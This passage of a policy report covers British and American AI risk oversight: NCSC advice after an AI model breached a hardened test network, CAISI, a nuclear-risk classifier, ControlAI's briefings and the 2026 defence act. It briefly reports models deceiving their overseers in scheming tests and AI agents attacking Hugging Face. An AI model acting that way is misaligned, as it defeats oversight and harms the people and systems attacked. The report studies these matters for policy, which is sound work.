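On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh responded for the NCSC in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. He told organisations to reassess their risks, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes faster. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* gives the timescale for those fixes as hours. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC also warned that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. By that standard, the NCSC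 should also review its own May 2025 estimate.

The speed of this response is an advantage of having testers and security officials work together. But the NCSC had been giving all of this advice for years. The test gave organisations a stronger reason to follow it, though a small hospital still won't have the staff to install every fix within hours.

### CAISI and its task force

The American testing office also hired people from outside government. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that its new head of AI safety was Christiano, who had also advised Britain's taskforce, and that he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%. The office, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It became CAISI in June 2025.

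Most of CAISI's staff are computer scientists, engineers and machine-learning specialists with experience at frontier companies, universities and start-ups, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026). Mahmood wrote the paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He put CAISI's full-time staff at 20 to 30 and its total funding since 2024 at $30 million, with no regular yearly budget. Britain had committed more than $330 million to AISI.

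CAISI has a lot of work for its small staff. In 2025 the Secretary of Commerce gave it six broad duties, and the White House's AI Action Plan added fifteen tasks, some of them overlapping. They include testing frontier models for chemical and biological dangers, looking for propaganda in Chinese models, helping to write standards for secure data centres and organising a hackathon. Intelligence agencies and other parts of government also send it requests.

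It gets help from a task force called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, which the office set up in November 2024 and chairs. This is separate from the White House task force under the Director of National Intelligence. The founding members of TRAINS came from the following bodies:

- the Pentagon's AI office and the NSA
- the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories
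- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, which funds and carries out medical research

The members were to develop new tests and carry out joint assessments. CAISI's engineers know how to question a model but may need a specialist from a national laboratory to recognise a dangerous answer about a pathogen or a power grid. Little of the task force's work is public, so outsiders can judge its design but not its results.

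### Testing for nuclear risk

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which neither an AI company nor the government can test a model alone. American law treats information about how to design these weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, so the company's employees cannot write a realistic exam on the subject, mark a model's answers, or ask a public panel of experts to do so.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has people with the necessary expertise. But it does not build frontier models and has no access to private conversations between a company's customers and its chatbot. The company has those records, the model weights and the technical means to change how the model responds.

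The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure setting in 2024 to find out whether they could reveal dangerous nuclear information. The NNSA and Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They announced it in August 2025.

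The method let each side protect its confidential information. NNSA specialists wrote a list of warning signs that they were allowed to share with Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial conversations, because it could not give the government real customers' conversations. In this preliminary test, the classifier labeled about 96% of the conversations correctly. It missed about one in twenty of the dangerous conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones.

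Results on real conversations are likely to be worse, because almost everybody who asks about nuclear physics has an innocent reason. Suppose one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would then raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. Anthropic met a milder form of this problem when news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons and the classifier flagged some of their harmless questions. Anthropic identified these false alarms with a second check that looked at several conversations together.

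Anthropic offered to share the approach with other developers through an industry group. The public still has to trust Anthropic and the NNSA. Independent researchers can't repeat the test because they can't see the warning signs, and the NNSA has not published what its specialists learned from Claude.

### A high score and a real laboratory

Zero Energy measured what models could do by themselves, but not how much they would help a human attacker. For biological weapons, that uplift matters most, because someone still has to do the laboratory work by hand.

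*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) presents written questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94% of the expert virologists tested, who answered questions in their own specialities. Someone who saw only that score could conclude that o3 gives an amateur the help of an expert virologist.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested this idea in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code. The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed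 the core set of tasks.

Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, so the AI models made no significant difference.

A written test supplies much of what the novices lacked, because the person who writes the question has already noticed that something went wrong and chosen the relevant details. A beginner looking at a cloudy flask may not know that it should be clear, and so never asks about it. Good advice also doesn't give anyone the manual skill to carry it out.

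The trial does not rule out that AI helps. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. After pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Because only nine people finished the core tasks, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect.

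The models tested are also much less capable than those of late 2026, and people have had another year to learn how to use such models. The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists either, who might gain more from the same advice because they can carry it out. Officials would have to repeat the trial regularly with new models, but it takes a summer to run and months to analyse, so the companies will always have replaced the models before the results are ready. Because written tests are much faster, agencies will probably keep using them to decide which models need a laboratory trial.

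### Rehearsing an AI incident

Officials cannot learn from a forecast or a test whether they would respond well. In June 2024 CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. More than 50 specialists from government and industry, including companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir, spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, talking through how they would respond and share information.

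A second exercise, in September 2024 at Scale AI's San Francisco offices, simulated an AI incident at a financial company. CISA used the lessons to write its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which it published in January 2025 after consulting about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries.

The playbook is mainly a guide to sharing information. It contains checklists of what a company should tell CISA about an attack on an AI system or a newly found weakness in one, and it explains what CISA will do with the report. This guidance is useful because a bank whose AI tool starts approving fraudulent payments may not know whether to call the software's maker, the company that trained the model or the government, and each may have part of the explanation.

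Reporting under the playbook is voluntary. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information gives legal protections to companies that share information in the way the playbook describes. Congress let that law lapse for several weeks in the autumn of 2025 before extending it. The playbook deals with cybersecurity, so it would be of limited use if a company lost control of a model that nobody had attacked.

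An exercise can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, but it gives no evidence that the invented crisis is likely. Its organisers may choose a scenario they already know how to handle. Participation is voluntary, so the companies that most need the practice may stay away.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for CISA's response playbooks to take account of AI systems. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommended that AI companies help with that revision. It also recommended regular exercises with companies and nonprofits, and a formal review after every serious incident. CISA's staff cuts will make regular exercises harder to run.

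### The case for a standing warning office

These methods produce warnings at irregular intervals, from different offices and for different readers. Several outside groups have argued that the American government needs permanent staff to spot approaching AI threats and alert the right people. Gladstone AI's plan for "indications and warnings" was one such proposal.

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues proposed an AI emergency preparedness unit. It would forecast dangerous AI abilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers in a crisis. They cited the White House pandemic preparedness office, which watches for biological threats and makes sure agencies have plans.

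Much of their proposal was about getting information from companies. Officials would regularly interview employees of frontier labs, as inspectors do in nuclear power and aviation, and place auditors inside the companies. They also proposed a hotline with AI specialists, an inexpensive way to address a problem in the loss-of-control scenario, where some of the company's employees are worried but don't know whom to call or whether anyone would take them seriously. They wanted agencies to agree in advance on what would trigger an emergency plan, so that officials would not have to argue about the threshold during a crisis.

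The government did not create the unit in that form. Egan and colleagues wrote after a new administration had made faster AI development its priority, and they presented preparation as a way to protect that goal. They argued that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades, and that an AI disaster could do the same to AI. They also argued that waiting for complete evidence would be dangerous because good safeguards take time to develop.

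They proposed making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and creating a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council. The working group would report regularly to Congress on new risks and possible responses, so legislators would not have to wait for a scandal or for an outside group to request a meeting before hearing from the government.

Mahmood, writing from further to the political right, made a similar proposal. He wanted CAISI to become a "frontier analysis unit" that sends a quarterly report, with a secret annex, to senior security officials and the leaders of the House and Senate committees on intelligence and China. His main example of a missed warning was the shortage of electricity for data centres. He argued that a small team could have foreseen it years earlier by extending the trend in computing power, and that the government could then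 have removed regulations sooner.

The example is persuasive, but Mahmood chose it with hindsight. The trend continued, and a team in 2020 would also have had to decide which other trends to ignore. A fair test of a warning office would count its false alarms and missed threats as well as its successes. That requires dated forecasts with probabilities, like those the NCSC publishes.

A recent warning gives some support to the idea. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) says the predicted surge had still not appeared in September. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise, which it dated to September. The warning therefore gave defenders about three months, enough time to install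 overdue security fixes but not to replace an old computer system.

### Cost, duplication and voluntary access

Mahmood would give CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year, a large increase for the office but a small sum by the standards of defence spending. Running a model against Zero Energy cost a few hundred dollars each time, far less than it costs to build a realistic range and hire people who can interpret the results.

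Money alone may not attract those people. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at $195,200, while Mahmood put the median pay of software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. He suggested special hiring rules and part-time service for experts who want to keep their industry jobs. Part-time service would help with recruitment but create a conflict of interest if experts assessed models made by their own employer or a competitor.

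His plan for CAISI also contains a conflict. He wanted it to analyse threats and test models, but also to be a "front door" through which companies ask for government help, including deregulation. An office that helps companies may find it harder to tell Congress that one of their models is dangerous.

Another office could also duplicate existing work. The State Department has had a Bureau of Emerging Threats, with a threat assessment division, since 2025. The NSA has an AI security centre, and the White House has its task force. Mahmood wanted to strengthen both the State Department bureau and CAISI and give them ways to influence other agencies. Two warning offices might catch each other's mistakes, but they might also send busy officials competing reports. Egan and colleagues' proposal to name one lead agency is simpler, though their working group would add another layer above it.

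The hardest problem is that American testers, like British ones, depend on companies' consent. Mahmood would keep reports from companies voluntary and confidential. Government specialists can find dangers that companies would miss, which gives companies some reason to cooperate, and OpenAI's models went through Zero Energy without their safeguards. A legal duty to report could also make companies more cautious, so that they hand over only what the law requires.

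But a company is most likely to withhold cooperation when a test could delay a valuable product. Egan and colleagues thought that voluntary sharing would probably become inadequate as openness grew more costly for companies. They wanted officials to plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary system failed, and they asked Congress to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. These measures would give companies a reason to keep cooperating. Some members of Congress have gone further and introduced bills that would give CAISI a basis in law.

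## ControlAI's briefings of legislators in Britain and Canada

ControlAI, a nonprofit campaign group, takes its warnings about AI directly to legislators. Its staff ask members of parliament for a meeting, explain why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask for a public statement of support. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human abilities, a much narrower meaning than the one the White House adopted in September 2026.

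By May 2026, 125 members of British legislatures had signed ControlAI's statement. One supporter, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, has proposed a ban on superintelligence and an emergency power to shut down data centres, but the government has accepted neither.

### What happens in a briefing

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began in the autumn of 2024. Its lead adviser there, García Martínez, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the team first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. That was slow, so the team also sent cold emails, and more people accepted than it expected. García Martínez followed up repeatedly with those who did not answer, and ended each meeting by asking who else might be interested.

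García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the people they met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using a chatbot now and then. One aide said that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. An MP usually has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, have none.

A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. It opens with a 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and its list of signatories, who include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. García Martínez found that parliamentarians who have just read those names want to know what worries the signatories, while a campaigner who simply announces an extinction risk has to prove it on the spot.

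García Martínez then explains that developers train an AI system on data and do not write its behaviour line by line, so they cannot fully explain what it does. As evidence, García Martínez often uses *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke and colleagues, 2024). Researchers gave models a goal and put them in situations where deceiving their overseers would help to reach it, and some of the models did deceive them. The tests show that models can deceive, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

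The adviser then compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show a product is safe before the public uses it. ControlAI also brings press articles and a YouGov poll it helped to run, in which 87% of the British public wanted the same rule for AI.

Finally, the adviser asks the parliamentarian to sign the campaign statement. It repeats the 2023 warning, praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It also calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. MPs and aides who saw the draft told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI recalled similar resistance in the American government. ControlAI kept the word, and one in three of the parliamentarians it met signed.

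### From regulation to prohibition

ControlAI met 84 British parliamentarians between November 2024 and May 2025. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find, because they had to take a position before their colleagues did. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez wrote that recruitment became easier after 40 or 50 supporters, when they began introducing their colleagues. The number of supporters passed 100 in December 2025.

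By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. About 42% were for MPs, 35% for peers, and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reported in March that the group had briefed 279 legislators across all the countries where it works, and more than 90 US congressional offices.

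One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing halfway through to ask what a single member could do about such a large problem. García Martínez has since raised practical steps earlier in meetings. With people who already support the campaign, the discussion is now about a prohibition on superintelligence "in the foreseeable future". ControlAI asks members of Congress for a global ban from the start, and the campaign's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, now presents prohibition as the way to prevent extinction.

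Because of this change, the 125 politicians can't all be counted as supporters of a ban. Those who signed in 2025 asked for binding regulation, which could mean compulsory safety tests.

### A contested forecast

Some parliamentarians object that AI company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez answers that independent scientists give the same warnings, that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees were willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars to do the same. This answers the charge of bad faith well, but it doesn't show that the warnings are correct.

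Experts also disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which García Martínez cites as an authority on the subject, records. In September 2026, some researchers and insiders put the chance that advanced AI would eventually wipe out humanity at 10–20%. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) notes that these were individual estimates, not a scientific consensus.

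Critics can say that the briefings present a contested forecast as settled. The campaign statement starts with a verifiable fact, that prominent people gave a warning in 2023, and then says that superintelligence "would", not "could", compromise security. The 2023 warning gave no probability and did not ask for a ban, and several of its signatories run companies trying to build very powerful AI. A legislator new to the subject may not notice how far the briefing goes beyond that warning. García Martínez also recommends simple points that a politician can repeat later, and it is hard to express uncertainty in such points.

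In reply, García Martínez says advocates should be open about how certain they are and admit when a question is outside their expertise. Several MPs and aides also said that technology companies often lobby them about the benefits of AI, so they had mostly been hearing that side.

The comparison with bridges is a stronger reply. A government asks a bridge's engineer for calculations even when experts don't agree that the bridge will fall. If AI is dangerous enough to be treated like bridges and aircraft, even a modest chance of disaster justifies asking developers to prove that it is safe. This argument supports the regulation in the campaign statement, but it is not enough to justify prohibition. ControlAI bases its case for prohibition on the claim that nobody can develop superintelligence safely or controllably, which experts dispute.

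### The comparison with eight other campaigns

In 2026 two members of Torchbearer Community, one of them writing as lgonza, published a study on the Effective Altruism Forum that compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Torchbearer collaborates with ControlAI, and some ControlAI staff founded it and belong to it. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The writers disclosed all this and invited criticism.

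They measured how many politicians each campaign signed up per year, and how many for each full-time employee who worked on Parliament. The four campaigns below are the most useful to compare. The others included Greenpeace's door-to-door canvassing and a group of Conservative MPs who wrote open letters against climate policy.

| Campaign | Supporters | Period | Staff working on Parliament | Supporters per year |
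|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 MPs, peers and members of devolved legislatures | 16 months | About 3 | 94 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 |

The study concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient of the nine. ControlAI started without advantages that helped the others, such as founders with political connections, famous supporters or a public that already cared. The People's Pledge, for example, won over Boris Johnson within ten days. The study recommends more money for ControlAI.

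The ranking is uncertain because it depends on which legislators are counted and when the count starts. ControlAI's 125 supporters include 32 members of devolved legislatures, and only about half of the other 93 sit in the House of Commons. If only MPs are counted, ControlAI recruited about 35 a year, far fewer than the People's Pledge. The study counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024. Counting from then would cut the overall rate from 94 supporters a year to about 75.

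The efficiency comparison has a similar problem, because the result depends on how many Zero Hour employees worked on Parliament. ControlAI signed up about 31 politicians a year for each employee who did this work. Zero Hour's figure is about 45 if it had one such employee and 22 if it had two. The campaigns also asked for different commitments. An MP risks almost nothing by signing a parliamentary motion, as the Big Ask requested, but might be ridiculed for a public statement about human extinction.

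Even a perfect recruitment rate could not show whether a campaign changed anything. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the referendum that took Britain out of the European Union. But Zero Hour, which has almost twice as many supporters as ControlAI, has been campaigning for its bill since 2020. Some of ControlAI's supporters might also have reached the same view from the news. ControlAI could test this by briefing legislators in random order and checking how many of those not yet briefed begin to speak about superintelligence.

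The many signatures have had little effect on policy, perhaps because ministers met the AI industry far more often than they met ControlAI. According to the study, British ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers, the MPs who hold no government post. Backbenchers can ask questions and propose amendments, but ministers decide what most bills contain.

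### The Lords debates and the kill switch

In January 2026, members of the House of Lords raised superintelligence in two debates, one about an international moratorium, and asked ministers whether the government would consider a prohibition. The debates put the question on the public record but did not change the law. In its *2025 Impact report*, ControlAI took credit for prompting both.

On March 18, Sobel tried to change it by proposing an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates the security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, which Sobel sponsored with seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, an independent and Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru.

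Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, as the amendment was titled, would have let the Secretary of State order a data centre, or an AI system running in it, to shut down. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something had compromised an important computer network
- an AI system had caused the problem or contributed to it
- the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale harm to human life

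The government would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation. Data centres would also have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular emergency exercises.

Miotti argued that the power would help if someone was developing superintelligence in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Sobel made much the same argument in a Commons speech on June 2, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). The amendment was narrower than that. All three conditions had to hold, and an AI system counted only if it was available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so the power would probably not have covered a company training a dangerous model in secret. The amendment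 mentioned superintelligent AI only in a separate duty to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of an emergency.

MPs debated the amendment on June 16. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Sobel said he would not push it to a vote but hoped the minister would consider adding it to the bill. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that when a threat to the systems of an organisation covered by the bill endangered national security, the bill already let the government give that organisation orders, including to stop using an AI model and isolate it. He agreed to meet Sobel and Melanie Ward, a Labour MP who had also spoken for the amendment.

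The Commons voted on three other amendments that day and rejected them all, then passed the bill without a formal vote (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). The bill went to the Lords without NC12.

Narayan had a reasonable answer to the request for a new legal power, but not to the practical part of the proposal. Even if a minister has the authority to order a shutdown, the data centre may never have rehearsed one.

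### The Canadian hearings

ControlAI uses the same method abroad with very few staff. Its one employee in Canada had met about 100 legislators in roughly nine months by May 2026, according to the study by lgonza and a co-author. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff had met 18 members of Congress and aides from more than 90 offices. The group has since supported a US kill switch bill.

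Miotti says the Canadian briefings led to a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence and the risks of AI. He and a colleague testified. Other witnesses included:

- Connor Leahy, who directs ControlAI's work in the United States
- Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI
- Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce those dangers
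- David Krueger, an academic who had joined Britain's AI taskforce in 2023

A public hearing is a better test of an argument than a private briefing, but these witnesses broadly agree about superintelligence, and several work for groups that want to stop it. A legislator who heard only them could mistake one side of a debate for the opinion of the whole field. Miotti's list is not complete, so other witnesses may have disagreed.

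The claim that the briefings caused the hearings comes from ControlAI itself. The group reports no change in Canadian law, though it has started campaigning for a prohibition there.

### AI as a national security threat

In July 2026 Luciana Berger, a Labour member of the Lords, was leading ControlAI's effort to have the British government formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. More than 125 legislators supported the effort (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*). Berger also wanted serious investment in Britain's own AI industry, because the country relied completely on American and Chinese models.

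Ministers already agreed with the second part. In an April speech, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called AI essential to national security and promised a plan for British chips, according to the press release *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. Kendall stressed the danger of depending on other countries, whereas ControlAI mainly worries that nobody, including the country that builds the technology, will be able to control it.

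That July, Oxford researchers Robert Trager and Amro Awad spoke to MPs about Britain's dependence on foreign companies for AI computing, without a campaign behind them. They spoke at Evidence Week, an event where scientists explain their work to politicians. They had found that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, because foreign companies own or run most of the machines (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). They recommended that Britain control the computers needed for critical national functions and build advanced AI jointly with countries such as Canada, France and Japan.

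Other researchers can check those percentages by counting machines and finding out who controls them, but nobody can yet check a claim about superintelligence that way. According to the Oxford figures, most of the world's computing capacity is outside Britain, so a British minister could not use Sobel's kill switch on it.

A day after the briefing, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published a report that reached similar conclusions. Oxford Martin School pointed out the similarity, but the briefing came too late to have prompted the report. The same events probably influenced both, including American export controls that had temporarily cut off access to Anthropic's newest models. An evidence session like this one gives MPs reliable facts, but unlike ControlAI's method, it does not produce a list of named politicians whom campaigners can ask to act on those facts.

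### The proposed ban and the government's answer

Sobel next proposed a bill to prohibit superintelligence. American legislators had a similar bill, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's version. The government called it the wrong approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government was still exploring other measures, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a summary of a Guardian report.

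The same month, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Such a bill could regulate powerful models without banning them, which is closer to what ControlAI's supporters had originally signed. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover. Lake kept pressing the issue as a backbencher. In November he was due to lead the first Commons debate on the subject, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026).

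Burnham gave his fullest answer in a speech on November 30, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). He called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he indicated international principles should come before a British bill.

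In the speech, Burnham expressed the same fear of losing control of AI as ControlAI but did not propose the same remedy. It is hard to say how much the campaign contributed to his concern. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026, but Burnham was not yet prime minister. By November he had other reasons for concern, including AISI's tests and the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

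A good argument for starting with an international agreement is that a British law could do little about a model that a company trains and runs in another country. But this would delay legislation in Britain, where AISI's testing remains voluntary for companies.

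## The 2026 defence act and its duties for the Pentagon

Congress had already put some of the same concerns into American law when British ministers began to seek an international agreement on AI. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires senior Pentagon officials to plan for AI systems more capable than any that now exist, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). It also requires the department to secure and test the AI it uses, and to add AI to its cybersecurity training.

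On December 8, 2025, the House and Senate Armed Services Committees released their agreed text of the act as an amendment to an unrelated Senate bill, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The House passed it by 312 votes to 112 on December 10, the Senate passed it by 77 to 20 on December 17, and President Trump signed the 1,259-page act the next day. Kraus (2026) observed in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release had taken place in the yearly defence bill.

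### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 creates the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its co-chairs are the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the deputy secretary of defense. Eleven other officials have a seat by law: the second-in-command of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard, four under secretaries, and the head of the Pentagon's AI office. The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives them six tasks:

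1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any existing ones, and for reducing their risks.
2. Forecast how new models, chips and other technologies could lead to AGI.
3. Assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any attempt to build AGI.
4. Study what advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks would mean for commanders, for training and for resources.
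5. Develop a strategy for adopting advanced AI, with guardrails against misuse, ways for people to override it, and measurable goals.
6. Analyse the threat from adversaries who use advanced AI, and develop defences.

The members have the rank to move money and change plans, but they also have to run the rest of the armed forces. No safety researcher or AI company has a guaranteed seat. The secretary may add people from "innovation centers" that link companies, universities and government, which could bring in some outside expertise, but the committee has no duty to consult anyone.

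The committee's work on threats is mostly about adversaries. Its duties to reduce risk and to preserve people's ability to override AI address loss of control only indirectly. It could meet those duties by discussing how a commander would switch off a faulty targeting tool, without considering a model that resists being switched off.

Congress used the term AGI in the law without defining it. Kraus noted that an earlier version of the defence bill defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Gladstone AI had used a much stricter definition. Because the law has no definition, the committee can't delay its planning by arguing that no system yet qualifies. But two officials could report different conclusions about China's progress towards AGI only because they define the term differently.

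The phrase "more advanced than any existing" systems creates a similar difficulty. If "existing" refers to December 2025, the committee's policy has to cover the models that companies released in 2026. If it refers to the time when the committee meets, the first task stops covering a model once it is released. The first reading is probably the sensible one, and the forecasting task covers current models either way.

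The committee also has no staff or budget of its own, so the Pentagon has to supply both from existing offices. One of these offices, the AI office, reportedly had several senior vacancies in November 2026. Congress authorised $150 million a year for two years in the same act for a Treasury programme to restrict American investment in sensitive technology in China and other countries of concern.

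### Three or four meetings

The Pentagon had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must meet at least once every three months, and the deputy secretary must report its findings to the congressional defence committees by January 31, 2027.

If the Pentagon set up the committee on the last permitted day and the members met at once, quarterly meetings would fall at the start of April, July, October and January, for a total of four before the deadline. If the members first met three months after the committee was set up, there would be three. In either case, the January meeting would come about 30 days before the report was due, when aides would probably have written most of it.

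The members can meet more often if they wish. Basumallik and colleagues, who made the same count, feared that the members would delegate the work to subordinates with less power and narrower responsibilities, who could then produce a report that satisfied Congress but put off the difficult disagreements. They also noted that the Pentagon had successfully used committees of this kind to speed up work on software and autonomous systems, so the format need not cause the project to fail.

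The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report, though the rest may go in a classified annex. Outside researchers will therefore be able to check at least some of the Pentagon's forecasts, which they can't do with a private briefing.

After the report, the committee continues until December 31, 2027, with no further document to deliver. Basumallik and colleagues thought it could do its most useful work in those eleven months, by updating its policies and spreading them through the department, but only if Congress kept asking about progress. Congress can apply more pressure by limiting spending. It did so in section 1509 of the same act, which limited spending on a programme to connect the forces' command systems until the secretary supplied a plan for guiding investment and measuring progress, but it attached no such condition to section 1535.

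### Securing, testing and practising with AI

Four neighbouring sections cover AI that the Pentagon already uses or is about to buy. Basumallik and colleagues list the main deadlines, which are shown here with the steering committee's.

| Date | What the Pentagon must do | Section |
|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | Set up the steering committee and a task force on AI sandboxes | 1535, 1534 |
| June 1, 2026 | Set up a team to assess AI models | 1533 |
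| June 16, 2026 | Update Congress on security standards for AI | 1513 |
| August 1, 2026 | Brief Congress on the sandbox task force's goals | 1534 |
| January 31, 2027 | Send Congress the steering committee's report | 1535 |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish a standard framework for assessing models | 1533 |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing its major AI systems | 1533 |

Section 1512 requires a cybersecurity policy for all AI systems the department uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the policy must deal with poisoned data, counterfeit parts, unauthorised access and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

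Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to work with industry and academia on standards for the physical security and cybersecurity of AI systems, then apply them to contractors through its purchasing rules or similar action. The standards must cover insider threats, tampering and theft. This gives the government more power over AI companies than voluntary testing does, because a company that wants a contract has to accept its terms. Senators proposed a separate bill on AI contractors in October 2026.

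The Pentagon must weigh the security benefits of its standards against how much they would slow AI down, which leaves it considerable freedom to choose weak ones. In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Toh (2025), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, noted that Section 1513 also does not address the danger that an agency, or an adversary who gained access to a model, could reconstruct personal data the model was trained on. Toh welcomed the attention to tampering and theft but thought that Congress was increasing the same risks by pushing agencies to depend on technology companies.

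Section 1533 sets up a team from across the department, led by the head of its AI office, to decide how to test models. Its framework has to cover performance, security and the Pentagon's ethical principles. Congress did not set the scores models must reach. Fixed scores in a statute would soon be out of date, but without them legislators will find it hard to tell whether a compliant model is safe.

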